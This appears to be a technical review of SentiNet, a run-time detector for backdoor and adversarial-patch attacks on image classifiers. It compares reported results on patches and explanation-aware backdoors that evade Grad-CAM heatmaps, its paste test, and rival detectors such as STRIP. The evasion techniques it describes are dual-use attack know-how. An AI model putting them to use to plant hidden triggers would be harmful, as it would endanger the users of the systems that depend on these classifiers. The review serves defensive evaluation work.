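A source-specific or very large trigger can get past SentiNet even when the mask covers it. An attacker whose trigger is small and works on every class has to interfere with one of SentiNet's steps instead. The obvious target is the heatmap. If the mask misses the trigger, SentiNet pastes a harmless part of the scene onto the clean images and finds nothing unusual.

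Chou and colleagues argue that hiding a trigger from Grad-CAM also makes it ineffective. A region that changes the label must matter to the model, and Grad-CAM shows which regions matter, so reducing the heat on a trigger should also weaken it. They found a steep trade-off between heat and effectiveness for adversarial patches on an untampered VGG-16. But other researchers have made patches and backdoors that keep working with very little heat on them.

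### The attacks that Chou and colleagues considered

The extended version of *SentiNet* mentions seven attacks by someone who knows every step of the defence, but describes only six. The missing one may target the class proposals, since the summary of that part mentions three attacks and the text describes two. Of the six, Chou and colleagues ran only the three that target the heatmap.

| Attack | Evidence | Their conclusion |
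|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image that imitates a patch's heatmap | Run, with an example | It works, but the attacker can't alter the whole image |
| Noise in one corner that should move the heat to another | Run, with an example | The heat stays near the noise |
| A patch designed to work with little heat on it | Run, 40 patches per setting | About 10% success at both goals |
| Two attacks on the class proposals | Argument only | Infeasible |
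| A model that responds strongly to the inert patch | Argument, plus results for two patterns | The defender can choose the pattern after training |

The first test shows that an attacker can in principle control Grad-CAM's output. Adding noise across a whole picture produced a heatmap that looked identical to the one produced by a toaster patch.

In the second test, the researchers confined the noise to the top left corner and tried to make the heatmap light up at the bottom right. The heat appeared near the noise instead. They conclude that localized noise can affect only the corresponding part of the heatmap, but a failed attempt is weak support for such a general claim.

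Grad-CAM's formula gives a reason to doubt the claim. It applies the same weight to every cell of a feature map, so a local change that alters the weight also alters the heat elsewhere. In the earlier 2×2 example, raising the weight of the lettering map from −0.2 to 0 raised the heat in the top left cell from 0.1 to 0.5, although nothing in that cell had changed.

### The measured trade-off

For the third test, Chou and colleagues first gradually reduced the heat on a working patch, and its success rate fell too. They then computed new patches for both attack success and low heat, with a weight that set how much each goal counted. For each weighting, they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 ImageNet images. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the heatmap's region was below 0.5.

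Patches that favoured one goal, hiding or changing the label, rarely achieved the other. At the best weighting, patches achieved both about 10% of the time. The ordinary toaster patch in the paper's main ImageNet experiment changed the label of 338 of 400 images (84.5%), so hiding the patch greatly reduced the attack's success rate.

The test behind the 10% measured overlap and left out the paste test, so the figure doesn't estimate how many attacks would get past SentiNet. A patch with 45% of its area inside the mask counts as hidden, even though pasting that piece might still cause the model to misclassify most of the clean images. A patch with 55% inside counts as exposed, even if the piece is too damaged to cause any misclassifications.

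The paper also doesn't define overlap precisely. One common definition divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover together. By that definition, a mask that completely covers the patch but is three times its size has an overlap of one third, so the patch would count as hidden.

An average over 40 patches can also hide a few very effective ones. The average would be 10% if every patch achieved both goals on 10 of its 100 images, but also if four patches achieved both on all their images and the other 36 on none. In the second case, the attacker would print one of the four. The results for the best patch at each weighting would be a better measure of the risk than the average.

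Even the best patch would only show what this search found on this network. Failing to find a hidden patch doesn't prove that none exists.

### Patches that work with little heat on them

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found a much weaker trade-off. Their patches covered 8.2% of the picture. They measured the share of the heatmap's total heat that fell on the patch, which would also be 8.2% if the heat were spread evenly.

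| Network | Ordinary patch: success | Ordinary patch: heat | Low-heat patch: success | Low-heat patch: heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG-19 figures come from 50,000 ImageNet images and the other two rows from about 5,000 each. The attacker's success rate fell by about 22 percentage points on VGG-19 and by under 10 points on the other networks. In another test, a patch in the top left corner raised the top right corner's share of heat from 1.7% to 7.6% and still succeeded on 83.5% of images. A localized pattern can therefore affect the heatmap some distance away, contrary to what Chou and colleagues concluded from their second test.

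Each patch in the table was computed for a single image, so many might have failed on other images and so passed SentiNet's paste test anyway. A more relevant experiment used 20 universal patches, one for each class in PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. The network was a VGG-19 that its developers had trained to produce more accurate heatmaps. The low-heat patches succeeded on an average of 93.6% of images, and 17 of the 20 were above 90%. The weakest, which targeted "cow", reached 34.3%. No patch had more than 3.7% of the heat on it.

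Some of the ordinary universal patches had little or no heat on them, although nobody had designed them to avoid the heatmap. The patch targeting "bus" had 0.0% of the heat and succeeded on 92.6% of images, and the patch targeting "potted plant" had 1.1% and succeeded on 98.7%.

Subramanya and colleagues did not run SentiNet, but its masks would probably have missed most of these low-heat patches. SentiNet keeps only cells with at least 15% of the peak heat. The median low-heat universal patch had 0.6% of the image's total heat. If it covered 8.2% of the image, its average heat was about 7% of the image's average, and therefore at most about 7% of the peak.

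Differences between the two groups' patches may explain part of the gap. Chou and colleagues followed Brown and colleagues' recipe, which requires a patch to work at random positions and angles, while Subramanya and colleagues kept each patch in a fixed corner. Neither group printed its low-heat patches, and the most important question for a physical attack is still open: whether such a patch would still work when photographed from different distances and angles.

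### Why heat and influence can come apart

A region that changes the label must matter, but SentiNet also assumes that Grad-CAM measures how much it matters, and this assumption is weak. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) point out in *DiffGradCAM* that standard heatmaps of this kind explain the raw score of a single class, whereas the probabilities depend on the differences between scores.

Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a photograph a score of 5 for "beagle" and 2 for "toaster". The probability of "toaster" is then 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. If a patch lowers the beagle score to 0 and leaves the toaster score at 2, the probability of "toaster" rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The patch changes the label without raising the toaster score, so a heatmap of what supports that score need not highlight the patch.

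SentiNet's class proposals don't repair this, because they can only shrink the mask and not add a trigger that it missed.

A defender could look for influence more directly by covering parts of the image and recording how the score changes. Subramanya and colleagues tried this kind of heatmap on the network trained for better heatmaps, using low-heat patches optimised only against Grad-CAM. These patches still received 31.6% of the heat, nearly four times their share of the picture, compared with 80.4% for ordinary patches. On the same network, Grad-CAM put only 3.2% of its heat on the low-heat patches.

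Covering the image one box at a time is slower than Grad-CAM but may be fast enough here. An 11×11-pixel box has about 440 non-overlapping positions on a 224×224 image. At the VGG-16 speed measured on a Pascal Titan X, that many classifications take just over a second. A large trigger may still work when a box that small covers part of it, so the defender would probably need several box sizes. None of the papers in this group combined a heatmap made this way with the paste test.

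### The attacks that nobody ran

Chou and colleagues dismiss attacks on the class proposals because selective search has no gradients for an attacker to follow and no training data to poison. A localized attack also can't change the parts of the image outside it. They add that the attacker would gain little, since bad proposals make the mask less accurate but don't disable the rest of the defence.

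The last point is the strongest, because SentiNet also tests the original mask. The absence of gradients is less reassuring, because attackers can manage without them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), describes attackers who query a system repeatedly and adjust the input according to its outputs. An attacker with a copy of SentiNet could do the same. Nobody can poison selective search, but SentiNet uses the suspect model itself to label the pieces, so a supplier who has tampered with the model may influence the proposals.

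To attack the inert patch, an attacker would have to train the model to respond confidently to the supposedly meaningless pattern. AvgConf would then be misleading, and clean and attacking images could look alike on the plot. Chou and colleagues answer that the defender can choose the pattern after the attacker has finished training and keep it secret. The defender can also compute a new pattern that minimises the model's confidence in every class.

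This is a good but partial answer, because the attacker has to commit to the model's weights before the defender chooses a pattern. Random noise and a checkerboard gave nearly the same results on the face-recognition network, which suggests that the defender can choose freely. But that network's attacker had not tried to interfere with either pattern, so the experiment doesn't test the attack.

The 2018 version of *SentiNet* also discusses an attacker who places several patches that target different classes. It acknowledges that the defence might catch one patch and miss another. The paper proposes repeating the defence until it finds no more attacks, which adds roughly the same running time for each extra patch.

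### An attacker who controls the training

All three heatmap tests used a fixed model that nobody had tampered with, so the attacker could change only the picture. A backdoor attacker may also control the model.

The 2018 version of *SentiNet* includes this stronger attacker in its threat model, where the attacker can control the whole training process, modify the model in any way and be someone the user trusts. But the tests against informed attackers never use these powers. The 10% result therefore applies to adversarial patches and gives no estimate for an attacker who can train a model to produce both the wrong label and a misleading heatmap.

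Later work shows that the trade-off can almost disappear for such an attacker. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports an ImageNet backdoor that worked on 99.97% of images, reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and no longer drew the heatmap to the trigger. The paper concludes that SentiNet can't detect the backdoor, but its evidence is heatmaps, not a measured detection rate. *DSBA* (2026) also compares Grad-CAM heatmaps without giving a detection rate for SentiNet.

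Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, calculated SentiNet's two measurements for backdoors that also disguise the heatmap. A classifier using those measurements could distinguish images with a trigger from clean ones with at most 66.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinary backdoors, its accuracy was at least 97%.

If the errors were split evenly, an accuracy of 66.4% would mean that SentiNet missed about a third of the attacks and flagged about a third of the clean images. Even this figure overstates how well SentiNet would do in practice, because Noppel and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled examples of the attack, which a real defender would not have. With Grad-CAM as the heatmap method, the disguised trigger still worked on essentially every image, and accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower, at about 91%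 compared with 91.9% for the original model.

In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Noppel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Coarse heatmaps probably didn't cause the failure, because SentiNet's measurements separated ordinary backdoors almost perfectly at the same resolution. The masks overlapped substantially with the ordinary triggers but hardly at all with those of the disguised backdoors, which suggests that the heatmap was the step that failed.

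*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against these backdoors and states that explanation methods can't detect fully disguised ones.

### The limits that a camera imposes

An attacker who controls training can also weaken the paste test, even if the mask finds the trigger. SentiNet's masks are imprecise, so it relies on the backdoor responding to an imperfect copy of the trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *BELT* that four older backdoor attacks evaded seven defences, with almost no loss in attack success, once the backdoors responded only to close copies of their triggers.

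Qiu and colleagues warn that too much of this strictness makes a trigger fail after even minor changes. This is a problem for physical triggers, because a camera can hardly avoid such changes. Chou and colleagues likewise argue that real-world attacks have to be especially robust and are therefore easier to detect. Their argument is convincing for the paste test, but it doesn't apply when the attacker disguises the heatmap, because SentiNet then never cuts out the sticker.

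## What have later benchmarks and comparisons found?

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences with shared code, which lets researchers test them under the same conditions. It has included SentiNet since 2024, but the BackdoorBench paper gives no score for SentiNet. A 2023 comparison of SentiNet with STRIP gives error rates, and STRIP did better in most of the tests.

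### Listed in BackdoorBench but not scored

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists SentiNet among 32 defences and classes it as an inference-stage method, meaning that it works while the model is in use. SentiNet first appears in the July 2024 version of the paper. The January 2024 version lists 27 defences, including STRIP but not SentiNet, and an early documentation page lists only nine, none of which checks images at run time.

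The main evaluation tests 12 attacks against 16 defences. SentiNet was not on the January list, and both versions of the paper report the same total of 11,492 evaluations, so that total almost certainly excludes SentiNet. Wu and colleagues name 15 methods when they discuss the results for each defence, and all 15 filter the training data, change the training process or repair the model.

The measurements also suit defences that repair a model better than they suit a detector. Wu and colleagues record accuracy on clean images, the attack success rate, and how often images with a trigger get their true label back. SentiNet leaves the model's predictions as they are and only decides whether to raise an alarm, so its detection rate and false alarm rate would have to be converted first. One of the benchmark's summary scores, the defence effectiveness rate, could include a detector:

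DER = ( max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. If a flagged image counts as neither a successful attack nor a correct classification, then at the original road-sign error rates SentiNet would reduce the flower's success rate from 93.7% to about 14.0% and clean accuracy from 90.2% to about 78.4%. Its DER would be (0.797 − 0.118 + 1)/2, or 0.84. A detector that caught only 72% of the attacks but raised no false alarms would get the same score. DER gives equal weight to percentage points of attack success and of clean accuracy, although clean images are usually far more common in use.

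SentiNet's average score over the benchmark's attacks would mostly reflect how many of them are within its scope. Of the 20 attacks that Wu and colleagues list, 13 use triggers that cover the whole image, which SentiNet was not designed to catch. The seven with local triggers include the source-specific attack by Tang and colleagues and a sample-specific attack, both of which defeat the paste test for other reasons. Separate scores for each kind of trigger would be much more useful.

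Most of the defences tested in the benchmark worked well against the BadNets attack, whose trigger is a small fixed patch. SentiNet handles this kind of trigger best, so a defender who can repair the model may not need a run-time check for it. A run-time check still makes sense when the defender can't alter the model, or when the threat includes adversarial patches.

BackdoorBench's README lists a file for SentiNet, `sentinet.py`. Anyone implementing SentiNet has to choose details that the original paper left open, such as how to combine several masks and how far above the curve a point must be to be flagged. Wu and colleagues say they exclude methods with several steps that depend on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because such methods have too many settings to reproduce reliably. The published SentiNet comes close to that description, since it uses selective search for the class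 proposals. Before comparing a score from this file with the original results, a user should check whether the code keeps the class proposals, which inert patch it uses, how it draws the boundary and which layer Grad-CAM reads.

### Small pictures and coarse heatmaps

The choice of layer matters because two of the benchmark's four datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, contain 32×32-pixel images. The README's example trigger is a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner, which covers 0.9% of an image that size. Convolutional networks usually halve the width of their feature maps several times, and each halving doubles the width of the image area that one heatmap cell covers.

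| Halvings | Final map | Pixels per cell | Cell, as a share of the picture | Cell area divided by trigger area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 6.3% | 7 |
| 4 | 2×2 | 16×16 | 25% | 28 |
| 5 | 1×1 | 32×32 | 100% | 114 |

The usual small-image version of PreAct-ResNet18, one of the benchmark's networks, halves the width of its feature maps three times. VGG networks halve it five times, counting the final pooling layer, from which *SentiNet* describes taking the maps. Unless the picture is enlarged first, the heatmap after that layer is a single cell, so the mask can only cover the whole picture or none of it.

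Interpolation makes the cut-out region even larger. Suppose only the corner cell of a 4×4 heatmap is nonzero. After bilinear interpolation to 32×32, about 109 pixels reach 15% of the peak, so the mask covers 11% of the image, or twelve times the trigger's area.

SentiNet's test can still work with an oversized mask when the trigger is in a corner, because the masked region contains the whole trigger and hides little of the clean image when pasted into the same corner. This may be why SentiNet's two measurements separated ordinary backdoors almost perfectly in Noppel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. A sticker on a traffic sign is harder to detect when the sign fills the frame, because a mask of that size would also include part of the sign's symbol. Benchmarks that always put the trigger in a corner could therefore overstate how well SentiNet detects physical triggers.

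One remedy is to enlarge the images and use a network trained at the larger size. If a 32×32 image is enlarged to 224×224 and the network produces a 7×7 map, each cell covers about 4.6×4.6 original pixels. This is 2.3 times the area of the 3×3 trigger, instead of seven times.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a patch trigger still works in a different position. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also worked with it in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This supports SentiNet's practice of pasting a region back in its original position.

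### A direct comparison with STRIP

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested SentiNet and STRIP on a new kind of backdoor, which is planted in a visual prompt. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels that a user adds to every image so that a fixed, pre-trained model can do a new task. In this study, the prompt was a frame 30 pixels wide around a 224×224 image. The attacker is the company that supplies the frame. The model is clean, but when the frame is added, it gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears.

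The standard trigger was a black-and-white square in the bottom right corner, 2×2 pixels on a 32×32 picture and 14×14 after enlargement. It succeeded on at least 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images with each of the four models. Huang and colleagues kept most of SentiNet's original settings, including the 15% threshold, 100 clean images to paste onto, random noise as the inert patch and a boundary fitted to 400 clean images. Their description doesn't mention class proposals.

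STRIP needs no heatmap, because it blends the whole incoming image with clean ones, for example 100 of them. An ordinary image loses much of its influence on the label in the blends, while a strong trigger still controls it. STRIP measures how uncertain the model's predictions are with the average entropy:

H = (1/N) · Σ over n of [ − Σ over j of p(n, j) · log₂ p(n, j) ]

Here N is the number of blends and p(n, j) is the probability the model gives class j for blend n. In an invented example with four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85 bits. STRIP flags an image if its average entropy is unusually low. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues state this rule backwards, with high entropy as the sign of an attack. This is probably a slip, because a detector that worked that way would have missed nearly all the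 attacks that STRIP caught.

The tests used 1,000 clean images and 1,000 with a trigger for SentiNet, and 2,000 of each for STRIP. A second experiment used a larger trigger at the centre of the picture and optimised its pattern along with the frame. The table shows the share of triggered images that each detector missed.

| Model | Corner trigger: SentiNet missed | Corner trigger: STRIP missed | Central trigger: attack success | Central trigger: SentiNet missed | Central trigger: STRIP missed |
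|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 0.05% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 0% | 96.4% | 63.8% | 5.0% |
| Instagram | 1.0% | 0.25% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 7.75% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 1.35% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3.3% |

BiT-M is a ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images, and the Instagram model is a ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. All four models date from 2021 or earlier.

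With the corner trigger, SentiNet flagged 8.5% to 11.3% of clean images, while STRIP flagged 1.15% to 3.65%. On three of the models, STRIP had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so a different threshold for SentiNet would not have reversed the result. On ResNet-50, SentiNet caught every attack and STRIP missed one in 2,000, but SentiNet raised about three times as many false alarms.

Huang and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to flag 1% of one set of clean images, but STRIP flagged up to 3.65% of a second set. A threshold chosen for a target false alarm rate therefore needs to be checked on separate images.

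CLIP was the hardest model for SentiNet. In every case where SentiNet accepted an image with a trigger, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. CLIP was a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and passes information between all of them in every layer. A value in a late layer may therefore depend less on its own part of the image than it would in a convolutional network, for which Grad-CAM was designed. This is a plausible cause of the failures, but CLIP also differs from the other models in its training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

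A coarse heatmap alone does not necessarily make SentiNet fail. On ResNet-50, SentiNet missed none of the 1,000 images, even though the corner trigger filled only about a fifth of one cell in the network's final 7×7 map.

### Weaker triggers and misplaced heat

Huang and colleagues present the central trigger on ResNet-50 as a way to evade both detectors by weakening the attack. The trigger succeeded on only 61.6% of images, and SentiNet missed 37.1%. They don't say whether the 1,000 test images included those on which the trigger failed. If so, 38.4% of the images were harmless, and there was no reason for SentiNet to flag them.

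SentiNet flagged 12.2% of clean images in this test. If it flagged failed attacks at the same rate, they would account for about 33.8 percentage points of its 37.1% miss rate, and it would miss only about 5% of successful attacks. The same correction leaves STRIP's miss rate at about 81%. SentiNet may therefore be considerably better than STRIP at catching a weak trigger, which fades when STRIP blends images.

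On the other three models, the central trigger succeeded on at least 93% of images and SentiNet missed between 64% and 99.7%, so failed attacks can't explain these results. The trigger with the highest success rate, on CLIP, was also the one that SentiNet missed most often. Huang and colleagues attribute these misses to Grad-CAM, which could not locate the trigger accurately.

Coarse cells are an unlikely reason, because the central trigger was 28 pixels wide after enlargement and would fit almost exactly inside the central 32-pixel cell of a 7×7 map. The frame may be part of the explanation. In an earlier test on ResNet-50 with a fixed trigger pattern, the success rate fell from 84% to 18% as the gap between trigger and frame grew from 26 to 54 pixels. This suggests the two work together, so some of the heat might fall on the frame, which is present on every image. If this is the cause,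 SentiNet would probably do better against a backdoor in the model's own weights.

Defenders should therefore test localization on the model they will use. They could paste visible test patches at many positions, including the centre, and check how often the mask contains the whole patch.

### Filtering training data

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares a new method, confusion training, with 14 existing defences, including SentiNet. The defender in this comparison tries to remove poisoned images from a suspect dataset before training the final model.

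Confusion training adds a small set of clean images with random labels to the suspect data. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary objects, but not the link between a trigger and its target class. Images that the network still fits to their given labels are therefore likely to be poisoned. Qi and colleagues argue that SentiNet and similar methods rely on traces of the backdoor that the defender can't control. They add that SentiNet's assumption about heatmaps fails for many backdoors whose triggers are not local.

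A SentiNet score from this setting would not show how useful it is at run time, because missed attacks and false alarms have different consequences there. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 1% were poisoned and SentiNet missed 35% of them, 175 poisoned images would remain, which might still be enough to plant the backdoor. At run time, the system can stop each attack that SentiNet catches, even if others get through. False alarms matter less when filtering data. A 10% false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 clean images, which most training runs could spare, but a car that raised an alarm at every tenth sign would be unusable.

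Filtering the whole dataset would also take about 10 million classifications, even with one mask per image. The defender can run these overnight, so the time per image matters less than it does for a vehicle on the road.

### SCALE-UP and TeCo

Two newer detectors change only the incoming image and check how the predicted label changes. One of them, SCALE-UP (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), multiplies all pixel values by the same factor and checks whether the label stays the same. Guo and colleagues observed that predictions are much more consistent under this scaling for images with a trigger than for clean images.

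SCALE-UP could work on a white trigger because amplification washes out the rest of the picture but leaves the trigger's pixels unchanged, since they are already at the maximum value. A flower or a coloured sticker would change along with the scene, so a defender concerned with physical triggers would need to test SCALE-UP on such objects.

TeCo applies several kinds of corruption to an image, such as blur and noise, and records how strong each must be before the model's label changes. For a clean image, these limits tend to be similar across corruptions, while an image with a trigger may keep its label under one kind and quickly lose it under another. According to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, TeCo uses a public package of image corruptions and builds on the first version of BackdoorBench.

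Neither method has to find the trigger, so they don't depend on an accurate heatmap, and both can in principle respond to triggers that cover the whole picture. They also don't need gradients, so they could work with a service that returns only labels. But they don't show where the trigger is. When SentiNet's mask is accurate, an operator can look at the flagged region and see whether it is a sticker or part of an ordinary sign.

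### Heatmaps in place of the test

Papers that propose new backdoors often list SentiNet among the defences their attacks resist, but the evidence for these claims varies widely.

| Work | What the researchers ran | What they report about SentiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Heatmap, paste test and boundary | Misses and false alarms |
| Li and colleagues | A rebuilt version of SentiNet | Detection and false alarm rates |
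| Lovisotto and colleagues | Paste test with a different heatmap method | Detection rates |
| Tang and colleagues | Paste test with the trigger's true location | Positions on the plot |
| *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* | Heatmaps only | No detection rate |
| *CUBA* | Heatmaps only | No detection rate |
| *DSBA* | Heatmaps only | No detection rate |

A heatmap that misses the trigger is a sign that SentiNet may fail, as the CLIP results confirm. But a few pictures can't show how often this happens. They also can't show whether the mask still includes enough of the trigger for the paste test to work, because the 15% threshold can keep an area that looks faint in a printed heatmap.

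Good heatmaps can also mislead, because SentiNet can miss an attack even when the heatmap finds the trigger. Before running SentiNet, Huang and colleagues checked ResNet-50 heatmaps for two example pictures, a ship and a dog, and in both the heat was concentrated on the trigger. SentiNet handled this backdoor on ResNet-50 but missed 35.2% of the attacks on CLIP. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the paste test failed even with the trigger's exact location, so a perfect heatmap would have wrongly suggested success.

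A claim that an attack resists SentiNet should come with the fooled counts, the detection rate for successful attacks, and the false alarm rate on clean images. It should also come with results for an ordinary patch trigger on the same model. If SentiNet misses that trigger too, the implementation or the heatmap may be at fault, and its failure to detect the new attack is not evidence that the attack is resistant.

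### Is SentiNet still a standard baseline?

Researchers still treat SentiNet as one of the standard run-time detectors but seem to run STRIP more often. BackdoorBench's README groups SentiNet with STRIP and TeCo, and the July 2024 paper also lists SCALE-UP as an inference-stage defence.

The 2025 and 2026 papers described earlier follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues included SentiNet in their NDSS 2025 table of detectors but chose STRIP for their experiments. *CUBA* (2025) and *DSBA* (2026) mention SentiNet but compare only heatmaps. Three papers are too few to generalize from, and other recent work may test the complete method. Among the studies compared here, Huang and colleagues published the latest error rates for the complete method in 2023.
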